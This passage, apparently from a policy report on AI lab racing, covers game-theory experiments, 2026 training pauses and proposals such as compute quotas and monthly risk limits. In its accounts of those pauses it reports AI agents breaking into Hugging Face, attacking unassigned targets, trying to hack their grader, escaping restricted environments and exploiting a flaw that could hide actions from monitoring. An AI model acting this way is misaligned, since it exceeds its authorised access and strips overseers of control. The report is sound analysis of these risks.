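With a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always chose safe development would average 59 units each over the expected nine rounds. A player who always chose unsafe development against a safe rival would average about 49, because the risk outweighed the better chance of winning. But a player who stayed safe against an unsafe rival would average about 5, compared with 27 if it also chose unsafe development. Between these two plans, a player always did better by choosing the same one as its rival.

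Players chose unsafe development about 56% of the time both when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%, although the researchers had predicted more caution at 90%. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, players chose it 64% of the time. A test of each player's appetite for risk, taken before the race, also didn't predict their choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. Among players who had just chosen safe development, the odds of choosing unsafe development next were about 83% higher if the rival had just chosen it (p = 0.002), which would raise a 50% chance to 65%.

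Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and it rose to 0.113 when the researchers left out each player's first choice. In a simpler analysis that didn't separate players by their choices in the previous round, those in front were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. The paper's title emphasizes this result more than the evidence justifies, especially since the researchers hadn't planned to test it.

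The finding that players copied each other is more useful to a lab's board, because it is stronger and fits the models. It suggests that if one lab visibly takes a shortcut, others could follow, and perhaps that visible care could spread the same way. But the players risked only their own earnings, and an unsafe choice couldn't ruin the other player or anyone outside the game, so the experiment can't show whether people are more careful when a mistake would harm everyone.

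In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, with 30 two-player races for each model. Over the first five rounds, the rate of choosing unsafe development ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The human average was 56%.

The researchers also ran races with three to five players, using two of the models. As the human study's title would suggest, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development more often in last place (33.1% of the time) than in the lead (19.7%). But when the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, the order reversed, to 50.2% in last place and 63.2% in the lead. Pham and colleagues think this may be because unsafe choices are what put a player in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development about as often in last place (86.5%) as in the lead (83.6%).

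The models also did not choose unsafe development steadily more often as the number of players grew. GPT-5-nano chose it in 16.2% of decisions with three players, 26.8% with four and 21.9% with five. This is weak evidence against Gan's result for larger numbers of labs, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt.

It isn't clear that the models were following the game. When Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22.2% of the time. When they showed it a correct calculation of what each choice would lead to, it chose unsafe development 61% of the time, up from 52%. If a model can't keep track of the race, its unsafe choices are poor evidence about the effects of competitive pressure.

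### Reputation, and prizes that go to later arrivals

Neither Gan's model nor the human experiment includes reputation. The experiment's players were anonymous, and the labs in the model can't win customers by being careful, though a real lab might. With Gan's value of κ, a reputation for safety would have to improve a lab's odds against each rival by about 10% to make up for a delay of 1.27 months. That isn't absurd, particularly when businesses and governments are choosing a supplier for sensitive work.

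But safety improves a lab's reputation only when outsiders can see it. Customers notice when a model follows instructions, and they will remember one that leaked their data. They can't easily tell whether a lab has spent an extra 10% of its compute studying how future systems might deceive their developers. A lab may get as much credit for a well-written announcement of that research as for the research itself. Reputation also matters less to a lab that expects the takeoff period to permanently settle which lab leads.

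Leadership may also go to a lab that arrives later, which the model represents with a low κ. If timing didn't matter at all, the ten-point transfer would leave the lab's chance at one third. The market so far fits a fairly low κ. Labs that lost first place on Epoch AI's index often won it back, so a lab that gave up six weeks lost little permanently.

Even with κ at zero, competing labs would go faster than under a common rule. Three labs would have a hurdle of 0.75% a month instead of 0.25%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12% instead of 6%. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the labs would give research 5.2% of their compute without the prize, compared with 0.72% under the common rule.

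The past is also an uncertain guide to κ during a takeoff period, when a month's head start could be worth much more research than it is now. A lab could at least measure κ in its present market by counting how many customers left when a rival released a better model first, and how many came back once the lab had caught up.

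## Making room for safety by pausing, pledging or agreeing common rules

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down in 2026, for between 11 days and about six weeks, and neither visibly lost its place among the leading labs. But pauses this brief barely show up in public scores, and they are much shorter than the extra year or two that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks would greatly reduce the risk. To gain that much time, he and some researchers want rules that would slow every leading American lab at once. The accord that six companies signed in September commits them to audits but doesn't limit their speed.

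### What the labs stopped in 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They attacked targets they had not been given and tried to hack the system grading them. OpenAI announced on 18 August that for two weeks it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

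In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured services, and OpenAI then fixed these problems. It got this much done in 11 days because the task was clear and the agents could start at once.

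Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

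The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic had less severe incidents of its own. In August it paused some riskier training environments for several weeks and moved about 150 engineers off product work. On 30 November, Amodei announced the six-week delay to the company's next major model. He said no incident had prompted it, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. A hundred people are about 2% of its employees, but capability research probably lost a larger share of its staff, because most of the earlier group came from the teams that make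 models more capable.

The delay applies to pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. Smaller research projects are continuing, and Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Anthropic has also postponed the general release of some advanced models.

| Lab | What it stopped | Length | Average gain at the frontier in that time (ECI points) |
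|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | 0.5 |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | 0.4 |
| Anthropic, November | Start of pretraining for its next frontier model | At least 6 weeks | 1.6 |

### Why the cost is hard to see

Even if both pauses had delayed OpenAI by their full length, it would have fallen behind by about one point on Epoch AI's index. That is well within the error on a leading model's score, so the scores can't show whether the pauses set OpenAI back.

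Shelving GPT-6.1 may have set OpenAI back more. If OpenAI had released the model in October, it might not have lost first place to Claude Fable 5.2 in November. If so, its caution put it in second place for eight days, which most boards would accept.

The effect on revenue is also hard to judge. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic's current models are still on sale, so the training delay has not yet taken anything away from customers. The postponed releases could reduce sales sooner. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, to $98.85. But one morning's rise is weak evidence, because the price was already volatile and had dipped below its initial $83 the week before.

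These cases show that a leading lab can spare at least a few weeks, but they give little evidence of whether it would do so without an incident. Incidents forced OpenAI's pauses, and a lab whose agents were breaking into other companies would have had to stop some work even if it had no interest in alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed parts of their training in the same summer, so neither had much chance to gain a lead over the other.

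Google seems not to have paused. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news and reactions, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and claims that the last one ranks first on a coding index. If Google leads overall by the spring, directors at other labs will probably blame the pauses, whether or not they caused it.

Anthropic's delay is the best test so far, because no incident forced it and no rival has announced a matching one. The result won't be known until the delayed model comes out, and the lab may lose less than six weeks. Suppose its compute doubles every six months and it had planned a four-month run using a constant share of that compute. If the run starts six weeks late, it has more chips throughout and finishes about four weeks late. It also matters how the lab used the chips in the meantime. If they went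 to other capability experiments, safety researchers gained time but no compute.

### Pledges that depend on a lead

A lab can pledge to pause development, as Anthropic once did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it will add as its models reach particular levels of capability or risk, and earlier versions committed it to pausing if those safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

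This condition exempts every lab from pausing when none has a significant lead. If the three labs in the example adopted the same policy, none would have to pause, however dangerous its next model was. If one pulled well ahead, the policy could require it to pause, but that requirement would end once a rival got close.

A reasonable argument for the condition is that a careful lab that pauses while level with its rivals may let a careless one take the lead, and would then have less influence over what happens next. But any lab that thinks it is the careful one can make the same argument, and most labs probably think so.

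By the time Amodei announced the November delay, OpenAI had matched Anthropic's best public model, so judging by public scores, Anthropic did more than its policy required. It might have believed it had a hidden lead in research automation, or decided it could wait six weeks without one. Amodei describes the recent measures as experiments and not permanent commitments, so outsiders can't rely on Anthropic to repeat them.

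Each lab could pledge to slow down for as long as its rivals did, regardless of how far behind those rivals were. In June 2026 Anthropic described something close to this, a global arrangement to slow or pause development, loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties. It said all the leading labs would have to take part and be able to show credibly that they were doing so, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, restraint can collapse when a firm can hide its progress for long enough, which supports the second condition.

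### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately. They wanted the option to slow down but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that labs must improve their models more slowly. He said AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He also thought a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, with greater abilities and the same disregard for its instructions, could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

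He had seen little point in earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have learned little about alignment from them. Current models do both, and he now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his uses for that time: alignment research, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), better tests, and fixing weak monitoring and containment.

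His plan had three steps. First, every leading lab would let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-level access. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. That step doesn't slow any lab down, but without it no lab could check whether another was keeping to the limits.

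Sam Altman agreed that labs needed to pace frontier development and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Neither endorsed the whole plan (Outlook India, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test.

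Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic partly support him, since labs evidently do hold models back when they see a problem. His argument is weaker when a lab hasn't noticed the problem, or when most of the harm would fall on other people. If the models in the last section are right, competing labs would then delay far less than they would all prefer.

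Antitrust law may prevent labs from agreeing on a common limit, even if they all want one. It generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, so three labs that promised each other to train fewer models could look like a cartel. Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and suggests that governments grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. A government-imposed limit would avoid the problem because the labs wouldn't need to make an agreement.

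President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay on the site The Algorithmic Bridge. It also quotes China's state-run Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Critics in China had some grounds for this charge, because Amodei wants to keep restricting chip exports to the country while asking it to cooperate.

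### How long a new model should wait

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that regulators could block a lab from training a dangerous model, using it internally or selling it. For the first 60 to 90 days, a much more capable new model could do safety work but could not help build its successors. A qualified agency could extend that period.

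The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, proposed letting labs use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Anthropic is now trying a 14-day version of this wait on itself.

The effect of a fixed wait depends on how fast AI is improving. At the current pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a nine-month wait puts a lab's AI researchers about 10 points behind its best model. If that pace tripled, they would be over 30 points behind.

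| Wait | Proposed for | How far the AI helpers lag at today's pace | At three times today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic, by itself | 0.5 points | 1.6 points |
| 60–90 days | All frontier labs, by Amodei | 2.3–3.5 points | 6.9–10.4 points |
| 9 months | All American frontier labs, by the AI Futures Project | 10.5 points | 31.5 points |

So the rule has more effect the faster AI progress is. The AI Futures Project hopes this will make it acceptable to people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development, since they would expect it to hold labs back very little. The nine-month wait would also give the public access to a model before the lab used it for research, and delay when an AI could sabotage that research or align its successor to itself.

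Nobody has measured how much research would slow down if labs had to use older models. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of its own AI, suggests that help from AI matters. But last year's model might provide most of that help. Auditors would also have to decide whether each use of a new model counts as capability research, and a lab could describe much of that use as safety work.

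In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the other principles would constrain a lab that wanted to get around them. He supports audited risk reports but doesn't see how to write a requirement that an unwilling company couldn't game. He adds that labs haven't given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because they also want to protect their methods.

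Anthropic's consistency is also open to question. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that a draft bill from Anthropic, known since October, would have overridden state AI laws. Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Charlie Bullock of the AI law organisation LawAI argues that the company's lobbying aims for minimal oversight, whatever the essays say. A rival lab's board can treat the six-week delay as better evidence than the essay or the bill, because the delay involves a real sacrifice.

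OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay. It relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives government no specific role. Such standards would be quicker to set up than a law, but they raise the antitrust problem more directly, and a company could abandon them whenever they became expensive.

### Minimum shares for customers and published safety research

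A government could limit the compute a lab has left for capability research, instead of limiting which models the lab uses. The AI Futures Project suggests that each frontier company devote at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable.

The lab in the example would have to raise customers' share from 60 units to 70, cut capability research from 38 to 5, and raise safety from 2 to 25. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also advance capabilities as much as devoting another 5% of total compute to capability research, so the lab would have the equivalent of 10 units for capabilities, down from 38. If its total compute stayed the same and progress were proportional to compute, work that used to take 12 months would take almost four years. If progress instead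 rose with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, it would take about two years.

The lab would have more to sell, though. It would serve customers with a sixth more compute, and Anthropic, which gives them about a third of its compute, would have to double that. Demand is high enough that Anthropic could probably sell much of the extra. This makes the rule easier for a lab's investors to accept than a plain pause, at least until customers lose interest in the older models.

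The 25% minimum avoids an argument about what counts as safety. If a lab has to publish everything it does with that compute, it gains nothing by relabelling capability research as safety, because it would pay for all of the research and its rivals would get the results for free.

But publication could make the safety research worse. A lab won't want to run experiments on its best models and production code if it has to publish the work, so researchers might end up studying systems that nobody uses. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capability research. Labs would publish their results and code by default, with exceptions agreed in advance for details such as a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold more. The government would raise the minimum towards 25% only if the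 arrangement produced more safety progress than capability progress.

Publishing the research doesn't make it useful. A lab that resented the rule could use a quarter of its chips on large, uninformative experiments, though outsiders would at least be able to see this. The AI Futures Project would also let a lab donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits.

The minimum for customers has its own loopholes. A lab could sell compute to a friendly company that used it to generate training data and sent the data back, or it could train on records of its customers' conversations. Under the proposal, labs would agree to do neither, and auditors with wide access inside each company would check that they complied. Whistleblowers and heavy penalties would help enforce the agreement.

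Measurement error could still be a problem. The earlier estimate for a lab determined to cheat was that auditors could measure its allocation only to within 6% of its compute. If so, a lab could use 11% for capability research while reporting 5%. By the square-root rule, it would progress almost 50% faster than an honest rival. Rules that set less extreme shares would be easier to check.

Critics also worry that such rules protect the companies already at the front. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argued in response to Amodei that rules for labs with large legal teams let those labs write the rules and shut out everyone else. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, but requiring a minimum share of compute to go to customers could still hurt a newcomer that had just become large enough for the rule to apply. Suppose it has 100 units of compute and customers for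 only 20. If customers must account for 70% of the compute it uses, it can run fewer than 29 units in total, with about 1.4 for capability research, while an established lab with the same chips and plenty of customers gets 5. A regulator could fix this with a lower minimum for new entrants, though larger labs could dispute every exemption.

### A monthly limit on risk

The AI Futures Project would ultimately prefer to limit the danger from each lab directly. The government would appoint several outside organisations to estimate that danger, with access similar to an employee's, and take a weighted average of their estimates. A lab above the limit would have to make its work safer or slow down.

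The worked example starts from an 18-month takeoff period and a 75% risk, figures that Gan later borrowed. The AI Futures Project supposes that regulation could reduce the risk to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three frontier companies share that 40% over the 18 months, each is allowed a risk of roughly 1% a month.

The numbers are easy to check. If three companies each run an independent 1% risk every month for n months, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

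1 − 0.99^(3n)

If each company's limit is 1% a month, the total risk after 18 months is 42%, close to the 40% target. But regulation is supposed to make the takeoff period longer, and over 30 months the same limit allows a total risk of 60%. To keep the total at 40% over 30 months, each company's limit would have to be 0.57% a month. Any regulator who sets a monthly limit therefore has to decide how many months it will apply for, or lower it as development slows.

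The AI Futures Project calls even a 1% chance of permanently losing human control, possibly with extinction, enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The project also thinks that getting the risk down to 1% may be very hard. A lab might need plans for a training run that produces a much more capable model than expected, or for a model that tries to get unmonitored access to a data centre.

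A risk limit would slow development at a better time than fixed compute shares would. Holding capability research at 5% of compute gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. A risk limit would slow labs most near the end, when mistakes are worse and AIs can do more of the safety work. It would also reward a lab for using a safer method that needed ten times the compute, or for withdrawing a model it had caught misbehaving, neither of which helps a lab meet a compute quota.

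The weakness of a risk limit is that somebody has to estimate the risk, and labs will push for low estimates. A hostile government could also use the limit to punish a company it disliked, since nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. Compute shares apply equally to everyone and leave less to argue about, so a government with little experience of AI should probably begin with them, even though a good risk limit would do more.

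### What happens if China doesn't slow down

An American rule doesn't bind Chinese labs. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads in raw capability by about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need longer, about a year, to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese labs would have fewer new American models and methods to copy. If Chinese labs began to overtake American ones, the United States could speed up again.

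This estimate is important but hard to test. If Chinese labs could keep up their present pace on their own, they would close the average gap in about seven months. Either way, a purely American slowdown could give labs at most about a year, the lower end of what Amodei wants, and a second year would need China's cooperation.

Weak security strengthens the case for slowing down. If a Chinese group can steal an American model soon after training ends, an American lab that races ahead gives both countries the model sooner. A lab that slowed down to protect its model weights could end up with a longer lead. Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models. It has also searched its own systems for security problems and corrected over 18,000 of them, according to Mathur. This security work would be worth doing even without a common rule.

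The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate coding, which its members' median estimates place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to impose strict limits now, but agree on a trial, such as a safety minimum of 5–20%, so that officials learn how to enforce one before they need it.

### Thresholds for later and audits for now

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, prefers to wait for evidence. It finds good support for the claim that labs are automating more of their research, but much less for claims about how far this will speed up AI or how dangerous it will be. It proposes that experts specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a lab crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff from that research to serving customers,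 building applications, or making further automation safe.

Nothing would change for labs below the thresholds, and even a "paced" lab might improve its models much faster than labs do today. Little would be lost under this version if the danger turns out to be small. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve could agree on a threshold in advance, because those who expect slow progress don't expect any lab to reach it.

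It depends on officials who can recognise the threshold and act in time. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year, which is about six weeks of Anthropic's estimated spending on safety compute. It also wants a consortium to develop ways to verify how labs use their chips. If research speeds up threefold while Congress is still debating the budget, a lab could pass the threshold before anyone has defined it.

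The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, is less demanding. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for the results. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though the text allows that its terms might later become law, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

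The accord doesn't set a minimum share of resources for safety or limit how fast labs can develop AI. A lab that gives safety 1% of its compute and a lab that gives it 30% could both comply in full. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Two labs could therefore pass audits that measured different things.

Its most useful part for a director may be the board committee, which is to receive reports from both the auditors and the lab's own staff. The committee could ask the auditor to check the lab's compute allocation and publish the result. If all six labs did this in the same format, they would have some of the evidence they need to hold each other to a common minimum.
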